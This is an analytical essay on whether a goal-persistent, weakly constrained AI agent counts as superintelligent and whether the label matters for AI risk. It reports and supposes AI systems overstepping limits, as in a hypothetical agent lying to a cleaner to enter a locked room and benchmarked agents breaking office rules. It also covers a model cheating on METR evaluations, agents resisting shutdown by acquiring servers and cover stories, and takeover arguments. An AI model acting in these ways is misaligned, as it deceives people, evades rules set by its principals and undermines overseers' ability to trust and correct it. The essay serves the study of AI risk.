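# Does persistent goal pursuit with few constraints count as superintelligence, and does the label matter for AI risk?

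## The question and the terms it turns on

Superintelligence, in the standard sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the best-known arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity rely on this definition or a similar one. It covers how well a system thinks, but not what the system pursues, how long it persists when things go wrong, or which means it will refuse to use. Some people who worry about AI think the danger lies in those other features. They have in mind a system that keeps pursuing a goal and accepts few limits on the means, but whose abilities might be quite ordinary. The question is whether such a system should count as superintelligent, and whether the label matters for AI risk.

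The systems at issue are AI agents, which are programs that work on a task by taking actions. An agent receives a goal, picks an action (such as opening a file, sending a message or running code), reads the result, and picks the next action. It repeats this until it finishes, stops on its own, or someone stops it. In most current agents, a large language model picks the actions, and surrounding software, called the harness, carries them out and returns the results to the model.

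### Three agents at a locked door

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to fetch a signed lease. The agent controls a small delivery robot and has an account on the office messaging system. The lease is in the locked records room. Under the building's rules, nobody may enter without permission from the records clerk, who has gone home.

The agent could come in three versions. The stopping agent tries the door, finds it locked and tells the manager. The rule-keeping agent looks for a scan in the shared archive, asks the landlord's office for its copy, writes to the clerk and comes back in the morning. If all of these fail, it reports the failure. The any-means agent tries the same things, but when they fail, it messages a cleaner who has a key, falsely claims that the clerk has agreed, and delivers the lease by nine.

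All three agents run the same language model, and they would give the same answers about what the rule says and whether the cleaner would believe the story. They are therefore equally capable, and the stopping agent could also have written that message to the cleaner. They differ in propensity, which is what a system tends to do when left to choose, rather than in capability, which is what it can do. Writers on AI risk don't always distinguish the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, lists power seeking and agency under "dangerous capabilities", next to deception, though power seeking depends at least partly on what a system is inclined to do.

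The agents are also equal in general intelligence, which is ability across a wide range of domains, including unfamiliar ones. The door hardly tests this, since whether they could also design a bridge makes no difference to the lease. A chess program, by contrast, searches persistently for winning moves but lacks the breadth even to represent a door. The errand does call on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goal one has.

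Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome. The rule-keeping agent and the any-means agent are both highly goal-directed, since each tries another route to the lease when one is blocked. The stopping agent has the same abilities but uses few of them.

Persistence means continuing to pursue a goal through failures and obstacles instead of stopping or asking. An agent needs some persistence to be useful for any long project. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) starts from this point and warns about the extreme case, in which an agent treats a shutdown order or a changed instruction as another obstacle to overcome.

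Resourcefulness, or finding means that nobody supplied or suggested, is harder to classify as either intelligence or persistence. The any-means agent thought of the cleaner without being told about her, which takes some intelligence but also a tendency to keep looking after the obvious options have failed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats cognitive resourcefulness as something that grows with intelligence. If he is right, it is hard to separate how clever a resourceful system is from how hard it tries, and that difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement about what to call the any-means agent.

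A constraint is a limit on the means a system will use. The system may hold the constraint itself, or someone may impose it from outside. The lock is an outside constraint on all three agents, but the rule about the clerk's permission stops only an agent that honours it. Persistence and constraint can vary separately, since the rule-keeping agent tries for as long as the any-means agent but won't lie.

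The remaining term, affordances, means the access, tools and permissions through which a system can affect the world. Taking away the any-means agent's messaging account would leave it stuck in the corridor, and giving it a master key would remove its need to lie, but neither change would alter the model itself.

### A real test of the door

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built something close to this case, in simulation and at scale. They wrote 97 office scenarios spread over seven invented organisations, each with staff, documents, chat and work tools, and in each one the agent could complete the task only by breaking a rule. The people with authority to lift the rule were away until the end. The researchers then ran 12 openly available models on the same tasks with and without persistence. They supplied the persistence from outside, through instructions to see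 the work through to completion and up to six automated reminders whenever the agent stopped early. (So persistence need not be a property of the model. A harness can provide it.)

Averaged over the 12 models, persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated the same rule in the request. Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this, because in 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. A language model judged a sample of 98 of those runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting.

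In one task, a research grant payment needed two signatures but had only one. A small model stopped twice, then released the money after the second reminder, using a route that the procedure reserved for a different situation. When the user had stated the rule directly, the same model did not release the money despite six reminders.

These results depended on the model as well as on persistence. Under the same pressure to finish, the rate of document-rule violations ranged from 1.0% in one model to 89.7% in another. That gap is much larger than the average effect of persistence, which was about 11 points. The models differ in many other ways, so constraint may not explain the whole gap, but some models evidently kept to the rule while the harness pushed them to continue. The design also meant that an agent that followed the rules could not succeed, because the rules required it to stop before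 finishing. Lee and colleagues tested only one harness and no proprietary models, and they did not test models whose training had itself made them persistent.

### Why training can reward persistence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For agents, the reward often depends on whether the task got done. In a typical arrangement, described in *SENTINEL* (2026), the model attempts each task several times, and an attempt gets the main reward only if the final state of the database and the final message to the user both pass a check.

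The simplest scoring rule gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else. If one more attempt at the locked door has a 2% chance of working, trying has an expected reward of 0.02 and stopping has an expected reward of zero. Unless attempts reduce the reward, trying has the higher expected reward however small the chance of success. The rule also rewards success equally however it is achieved, so if lying to the cleaner works more often than writing to the clerk, lying has the higher expected reward. Designers can add a penalty for breaking rules. But if the lie succeeds with probability *p*, and a penalty of size *c* follows with probability *q*, lying still has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever *p* is greater than *q* times *c*. The agent never has to do this calculation, because over thousands of attempts training favours whatever behaviour happened to score.

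Real scoring rules are more elaborate. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a scheme for training agents to recover from failures, a completed task earns the full 1.0 if it takes 12 steps or fewer. Each further step reduces the reward by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.3. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions the agent got right. So finishing in 30 steps earns 0.64, and finishing in 60 still earns 0.3, which an agent that stops early can match only if it got every required action right. The scheme also cuts the reward for repetition, to zero after four or more identical calls, so it comes closer to rewarding resourcefulness than stubbornness. The reward has no positive term for correctly giving up. The agent learns to stop from a separate set of constraints and from practice on tasks it cannot complete.

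Reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce persistence without limits. *SENTINEL* adds checks on intermediate steps, including whether the agent respected constraints before it changed anything, and a designer could also reward an agent for stopping when it should. But a reward for finishing favors persistence by default, and behavior that fits this pattern, at least on the surface, has appeared in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, while a newer one often kept trying.

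Training can also produce persistence that has little to do with goals. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent's task was replaced partway through. In all three test environments, ordinary reinforcement learning made a small model more likely to continue with the old task's actions. This behavior is closer to habit than to the behavior of the any-means agent, which would drop any action once it stopped serving the goal.

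### Two claims about intelligence and goals

Most of the argument about dangerous agents rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step to something else. Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard form in 2012, though Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, finds it implicit in work by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2008. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a superb planner could in principle have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not how likely real systems are to have them, and Bostrom adds that giving a system a goal of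 one's choice might be hard in practice.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason for the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The idea starts with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. His example was a chess robot, which has a reason to avoid being turned off because it could then play no more chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, he predicted that an advanced system would treat barriers to improving itself as "problems to solve". Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He noted that people have no drive to file tax returns but do so because it serves their other ends. He also thought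 that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise reasons to pursue such subgoals, so the claim concerns an agent's ability as well as its goals.

### Two questions and three answers

The first question is whether the any-means agent counts as a superintelligence. The answer depends on what the word means, and on whether persistence and resourcefulness are part of intelligence or separate from it. The second question is whether the label changes anything that matters in practice, such as what people expect from a system, which precautions they take, or which laws apply. Classifying a system differently doesn't change what it can do, but a label can still affect what people pay attention to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) introduces the model chiefly responsible for a break-in at another company as "highly capable", while the outside investigators at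 Redwood Research introduce it as "highly-persistent". Both descriptions may well be accurate, but they lead readers to look for different remedies.

The practical question depends on where the danger lies, and people disagree about that. One view is that it lies in general intelligence, so people should worry about a system that can outthink them across the board, while an agent that tricks a cleaner is a familiar kind of nuisance. A second view is that it lies in unchecked goal pursuit, so the agent is already dangerous at the records room door, whatever its other abilities. A third view is that it lies in the combination. On this view, an agent that will use any means threatens more than a lease only as its abilities grow, and great ability becomes a threat only when something drives the system past the limits people set.

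## Whether a persistent, unconstrained agent counts as superintelligent

On the standard definition, the any-means agent is not a superintelligence. Getting a lease out of a locked room by nine in the morning shows nothing about its ability in physics, medicine or law, and persistence can't give it that breadth. Persistence counts more towards intelligence under definitions based on results, because a system that keeps trying achieves more than an equally knowledgeable system that quits, but those definitions don't make the agent superintelligent either.

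### Definitions of superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). The word "all" matters because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people, and its designs would lead to better designers still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at only a few activities might be useless at designing machines, and then the process would never start, however persistently the machine worked.

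Good treated obedience as separate from intelligence, so an ultraintelligent machine might or might not accept limits. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, and lists social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among them. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they aren't intellects, and they do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The exclusion of companies suggests that persistence alone doesn't qualify, because a large company may be the most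 persistent pursuer of goals that most people ever deal with. It outlives its staff and can try again for decades after a failure.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom settled on the standard wording, which refers to cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest" and drops the 1998 definition's list of fields. The change matters slightly for the any-means agent. Someone could argue that general wisdom, which was on the 1998 list, includes knowing when a lease isn't worth lying for, and that argument is weaker under the newer wording. But the agent doesn't meet either definition, whether or not it is wise, because its abilities are too narrow.

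These definitions also put all three agents from the records room in the same class, because they share a language model. None of them is superintelligent if that model is ordinary, but all three are if it outperforms the best experts in nearly every field. That includes the stopping agent, which tries the handle and goes back to the manager.

There is one way for persistence to matter even here, because performance depends partly on effort. Suppose a model knows enough to settle hard open questions in mathematics but abandons each one after ten minutes, while the same model in a more persistent harness works on each for a month. Mathematicians would still outperform the model that quits, and might not outperform the one that continues. If a system's knowledge already puts it close to the line in most fields, then persistence could carry it over. That is probably the best case for counting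 persistence under the standard definition, and it helps only a system that already has nearly everything else. (Official usage is a different matter, since a US order of September 2026 renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".)

### Definitions of intelligence

"Super" only says how much. What there is a lot of depends on the definition of intelligence, and here the disagreement is wider.

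Bostrom's 2012 account treats intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. By that standard, the any-means agent earns some credit for its plan with the cleaner. The rule-keeping agent earns the same credit, because it could have worked out the same plan and rejected it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, similarly divide intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. Persistence is harder to separate from steering. The stopping agent predicted everything correctly but got nothing onto the manager's desk. It may have been unable to steer, or able but disinclined, which is again the question of capability and propensity.

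One way to avoid that difficulty is to define intelligence as only the ability to understand how to do a task, and to treat the motivation to use that ability as separate. People already talk this way when they call a student bright who never hands in homework. On this definition, the three agents are equally intelligent, and no amount of persistence makes an agent more intelligent.

Understanding is hard to measure in a system that doesn't use it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) considered an agent with no objective, or no desire to act on its environment. They allowed that it might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They therefore included the pursuit of goals in their widely quoted definition, which they based on what psychologists' definitions had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's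 ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring intelligence by achievement. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program needn't have learned in that way, because its programmers can give it as much skill as they want by supplying the knowledge directly or by supplying practically unlimited training data. Chollet thought that people who take the program's skill for intelligence are confusing a process with its product, since the intelligence was in the researchers who made the program.

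His own definition of intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for a similar time on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of such a broad notion reduces to it.

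Chollet's definition is the least favorable to a persistent agent. If two systems start out equal and one reaches a given skill after a thousand attempts while the other needs only ten, the first is less intelligent because it used more experience. His formal model also assumes that the system is trying to do well, and doesn't explain why it tries. Resourcefulness counts for more under his definition, at least when it means finding a route in an unfamiliar situation with little practice. The any-means agent's idea would count for something if the agent had never encountered a locked room, a cleaner or anything like them, but for much less if its training included thousands of similar errands.

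### Three systems compared

Three systems more extreme than the office agents can help test the definitions. The first is a chess engine that beats every human player. The second is an agent that can only obtain documents from offices, but never stops trying and will use any means. The third answers questions better than the best experts in practically every field but takes no other action.

| Definition | Chess engine | Narrow, tenacious agent | Broad question-answerer |
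|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligence | No, one activity | No, one activity | Yes, if its answers cover every intellectual activity |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No, one field | No, one field | Yes, with some doubt about social skills |
| Skill at prediction, planning and means | High, within chess | Fair, within its errands | High, when someone asks for a plan |
| Prediction and steering | High at both, within chess | Steers well in one setting | Predicts well, steers only through its answers |
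| Understanding a task, without the motivation | Narrow at best | Narrow | Broad and deep |
| Legg and Hutter's achievement of goals | Very low | Very low | High only where answers achieve the goal |
| Chollet's efficiency of learning | Skill without intelligence | Low, if it succeeds by repeated attempts | Unclear, since training data may explain the skill |

The tenacious agent does not count as superintelligent in any row, and its column would look almost the same if it kept every rule. The definitions differ mainly on the question-answerer. It is the best candidate for superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, but the lease would stay in the records room unless a person carried out its advice. Someone who finds it odd to call a system superintelligent when it never does anything is probably using a concept closer to Legg and Hutter's.

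### What persistence adds to the Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula, which makes it possible to see exactly what persistence contributes. An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so it could be a game, a puzzle or an office. The rewards in any one environment can add up to at most 1. The score, called universal intelligence, is

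Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. To score highly, an agent therefore needs to do well in the simple environments and in as many of the complex ones as it can.

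If the sum covered only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The highest possible score would be the total of these weights, 0.875.

| Agent | Reward at weight 1/2 | Reward at weight 1/4 | Reward at weight 1/8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow agent, perfect at one complex task | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| General agent that gives up early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
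| The same agent with persistence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The same agent, also breaking rules that the reward does not record | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7875 |

The narrow agent can't improve, since it already gets everything available in the only environment it can handle. Legg and Hutter reached the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its value is very high in the chess environment but low elsewhere, and the chess environment has a small weight. They ranked it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, picks the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. That program ranks higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment, even though it would be hopeless at chess.

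Persistence raises the general agent's score from 0.4375 to 0.7, an increase of 60%, although its knowledge and understanding are unchanged. Breaking rules adds another 0.0875. The formula can't separate these gains from a gain in understanding because π stands for the agent's rule for choosing its next action given everything that has happened so far. Ability that the agent never uses doesn't add to its score. Two systems with the same knowledge but different tendencies choose different actions, so they are different agents with different scores.

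Legg and Hutter could reasonably reply that this is no mistake, because they set out to measure how well an agent achieves goals, and an agent that quits achieves fewer of them. They could also reply that a rule that doesn't affect the reward was never part of the goal. If the designer of the environments penalizes rule-breaking, and the penalties cut the last agent's average reward from 0.9 to 0.6, its score falls to 0.525, well below the 0.7 it could get by persisting within the rules. That works in a toy case with three environments, but it is harder in an office, where nobody thought to write down many of the rules that matter.

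They did see a problem with one kind of persistence. Given a very long time, they noted, an agent might solve a difficult problem just by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which might not take much intelligence. Their remedy is to let each environment set the reward for a late success. For example, a lock might have a four-digit code. If the reward for the right code is 1 no matter when it is entered, an agent that tries all 10,000 codes in order is certain to earn 1, the same as an agent that reads a clue and enters the code at once. If the reward instead starts at 1 and halves with every attempt, the first agent can expect about 0.0002, while the second still gets 1. Both versions meet the formal requirements, so the score penalises brute persistence only in environments where delay reduces the reward.

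Elsewhere in the same paper, Legg and Hutter readily accept this consequence. They discuss a machine that looks up its behaviour in an impossibly large table, and say they do not care whether an agent is clever or absurdly inefficient, as long as it succeeds across a wide range of environments.

The choice of weights is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justified giving simple environments more weight by citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects that justification. The weights matter a great deal for narrow agents. If the toy agent's one task had been the simplest of the three, it would have scored 0.5 and beaten the general agent that gives up early. The effect of persistence depends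 less on the weights, because raising an agent's reward in every environment raises its total under any positive weights.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that the 2007 paper describes under the heading "A super intelligent agent", is at the top of the scale. At each step it considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run it. AIXI is persistent and unconstrained, in that it tries again whenever doing so has the higher expected reward and respects no limit except one that affects its reward. This helps the case for calling such an agent superintelligent, but AIXI has the highest possible score because it pursues reward this way in every environment and draws the best available conclusions from its evidence. An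 equally relentless agent without that breadth would be close to the narrow agent that scores 0.125.

### The same effect in a real measurement

Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score of a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never show how close it is. Practical tests use a limited set of tasks, and their designers still have to decide what counts as success. A June 2026 test of one AI model shows how much the results can depend on that decision.

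METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a model software tasks and records how long skilled people need for them. It then calculates the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWEEK, 2026) points out that this is not how long a model can run continuously. A model with a ten-hour horizon might need only minutes for a task that takes people ten hours.

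METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

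The largest of these figures is about 24 times the smallest, though all of them are for the same model. The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks against its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The Decoder lists the preview version of Mythos at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 would be far ahead of both Claude models.

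The lower figure, 11.3 hours, may understate what the model can do. It counts every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure, but such an attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. The model's propensity to cheat may therefore lower the estimate of its capability. Counting these attempts as successes measures how often the model gets a passing result by any route, which is close to the last row of the toy table. Discarding them avoids both errors but loses evidence, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

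METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The test was already near its limit, since, as The Decoder reports, only five of the 228 tasks run to 16 hours or longer. METR also thinks that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats. For its overall judgement it relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that this changed none of its conclusions, though it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

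In 2007, Legg and Hutter anticipated a more extreme way for scores like these to go wrong. They wrote that if an agent had complete control over its own reward, their framework would become meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol had nothing like complete control. But the more a system can influence its score by means the scorer didn't intend, the less the score measures anything else, and a persistent system with few constraints is the kind most likely to find those means.

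### Whether intelligence is a single scale

This assumes that it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that in general it doesn't, or at least not in the way that the usual progression from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence requires. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weigh them. If one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, someone could build an equally plausible formula that gave it a very different number.

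They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. A single test therefore shows little about a system's other abilities. A high IQ score doesn't establish that a machine is broadly competent, because the machine may lack whatever links puzzle-solving to other abilities in people. A ridiculous mistake doesn't disprove broad competence either, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack general intelligence.

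The two formal definitions disagree about whether to measure intelligence by a human standard. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that favours no species. Chollet rejects that aim and argues that intelligence has to be measured against a definite range of tasks, and that only tasks relevant to humans can be meaningfully assessed at present. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find this human standard arbitrary too, since it rewards what one species happens to be good at. But an absolute scale can't show which systems are "super" unless we know where humans fall on it. Legg and Hutter didn't know, and suggested that a person's score might not be very high compared with that of some learning programs.

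Bostrom's work contains at least three conceptions of intelligence, and a persistent, unconstrained agent fares differently under each. His definition of superintelligence concerns performance across the many domains that interest people, and the agent plainly falls short of it. When he describes a machine matching one human, then all of humanity combined, and then going far beyond, he treats intelligence as a single rising scale, where the agent has no clear position. His account of goals treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and the agent does quite well at the last of these. Critics say the argument for existential risk depends on shifting between such meanings, but the shift also confuses the narrower question of what to call the agent.

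Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, more of the concept of superintelligence survives than their proposal to abandon the term suggests, because Bostrom's definition doesn't strictly need a single scale. Suppose people score 5 in each of three domains, and a machine scores 9, 9 and 2. Whether the machine is more intelligent overall depends on how the domains are weighted. With equal weights it averages about 6.7, which is higher than the people's 5. If the third domain gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, its average drops to 3.4, and it scores lower than the people. A second machine that scores 9 in all three domains is more intelligent under any weights. Bostrom's definition describes something very close to this second machine, and anyone can check whether a machine meets it one domain at a time, without combining the scores.

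The list of domains is still somewhat arbitrary, as is the number of exceptions that "virtually all" allows. If intelligence has no common scale, most talk about amounts of it makes little sense, including claims that one superintelligence is twice as intelligent as another or that intelligence is growing exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that an exponential curve needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. They also think a system that beats people at virtually everything is much less likely to appear than one with great strengths and odd weaknesses. This forecast about which systems people will build could be wrong even if they are right about the scale.

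The any-means agent also fits a lopsided profile. An agent that can make ten thousand attempts in a night without getting tired or embarrassed is superhuman at persisting, in the way that a chess engine is superhuman at chess. Whoever is responsible for the records room would want to know about that ability.

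## The view that general intelligence is the danger

People who think general intelligence is the danger can accept that an agent is superhumanly persistent and still consider it a small problem. Once someone discovers the trick with the lease, they can close the agent's messaging account or tell the cleaners to call the clerk before opening a door for anyone. These people worry about a system against which no such fix would work, because it understands accounts, clerks and cleaners better than whoever is trying to stop it.

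People who hold this view don't claim that intelligence does harm on its own. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets out the premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One premise, which the book barely argues for, is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligent AI without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If so, almost any very powerful system will pursue goals persistently, so ability, rather than persistence, must explain why one system is a nuisance and another a catastrophe.

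### The comparison with other animals

Bostrom's 2014 book opens with the best-known argument for the view. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, he writes, but a modest advantage in general intelligence gave people language, technology and complex social organisation. The advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and Bostrom thinks the fate of people could come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way.

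A silverback gorilla may die defending his patch of forest, but loggers can still clear it. If the comparison with humans and AI holds, the gap in what each side can understand and make matters far more than how much each side wants to win.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use a different comparison, an adult among three-year-olds. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its developers make 10,000 copies, and the copies design the next generation. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the result might be as hard for people to contain as the adult would be for the children. The children are persistent and outnumber the adult, but they can't contain the adult because they can't work out what the adult will do next.

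### Why breadth matters

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute humans' advantage over other animals to the breadth of their abilities. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but neither can do what the other does. People have gone faster and deeper than both in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering task harder than making a spear.

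Yudkowsky and Soares would judge how general a mind is by how much it learns, not by how much it knows. They describe two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on those routes, but Beth is better at driving everywhere else and can plan a way round rush-hour traffic.

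Suppose a burst pipe closes one of Alice's streets. She will meet the same barrier however often she sets off again, while Beth can look at her map and find another route. On this view, the any-means agent is resourceful because it has a little of what Beth has. It thought of using the cleaner to get through the door because it knew enough about buildings, working hours and people. A system that could get round almost any obstacle, including kinds it had never met, would need a usable map of almost everything, and so would have general intelligence.

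Ambitious goals need more breadth because they run into more kinds of obstacle. An agent that tried to keep running after its owner had decided to switch it off might need servers to run on, money to pay for them, a cover story, and a way to deal with lawyers or the police. Suppose a plan meets ten obstacles, each from a different field. An agent that can handle 90% of fields has a 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, chance of getting past them all. The chance is about 0.1% for an agent that can handle half of all fields, and about 90% for one that can handle 99%. This assumes that the obstacles are independent and that there is only one way past each. A real agent could often avoid an obstacle it couldn't solve, but only if it knew of another way.

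Some tasks that once seemed to require general intelligence can be done without it. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong that explains human success in much the same way, concedes that people built a superhuman Go program without building a general AI. A narrow system might also be enough for a task that does great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves worry about AI that helps terrorists design pathogens or attack power grids, and neither task requires expertise in virtually all domains. In those cases, though, a person supplies the goal and handles any obstacles the system can't.

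Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They treat it as a matter of degree, and count the algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo as more general than Deep Blue because they could also master chess and Atari games, though neither system could have gone to the shop for milk. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a stricter version of the view, in which general intelligence is all or nothing, and concludes that no AI can be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. The uneven abilities of current models count against this stricter version. A defender can reply that current models don't have general intelligence yet, which makes the claim hard to test before it matters.

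### From achieving goals to winning a conflict

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) argue in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a system whose breadth gives it more ways to reach its goals would usually prevail over people who want something else. They claim that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense "measures what matters for control", because a more intelligent agent has more control over the parts of its environment that matter to its goals. They expect that if two agents in a shared environment have incompatible goals and significantly different intelligence scores, the more intelligent one will "typically" succeed.

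But the score is a weighted average over every environment, so an agent with a higher score can still lose a conflict that takes place in one of them. In the toy version with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, an agent that earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.7. A rival that earns 0.3, 0.3 and 1 scores 0.35, but would probably win a conflict in the last environment, where it does far better. Legg and Hutter ranked a very simple learning program above Deep Blue, even though Deep Blue would beat it at chess.

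The two sides may also start from unequal positions. The score compares agents that face the same environments from the same start, whereas people would enter a conflict with AI already controlling the power stations, the bank accounts and the off switch. A big enough advantage in ability might overcome that, but the formula doesn't indicate how big. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

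Everitt and colleagues' claim is more plausible when a conflict lasts a long time and spreads over many fields. The average is then a better guide, and the broader agent can avoid contests it would lose, just as someone who is bad at chess can refuse to settle a dispute by playing it. So "typically" seems fair for long, open-ended conflicts between sides with similar resources, but a conflict between one AI system and humanity would not begin under those conditions.

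Their claim also supports the rival view, because persistence raises an agent's Legg-Hutter score. If that score measures what matters for control, then persistence is part of what matters. Anyone who argues that the danger comes from cognition specifically needs a narrower definition of intelligence, and then has to show separately that intelligence in that sense leads to power.

### The objection that intelligence is not power

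The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran into this difficulty in a conversation he describes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and the other person asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power may be less closely related to that skill than to height.

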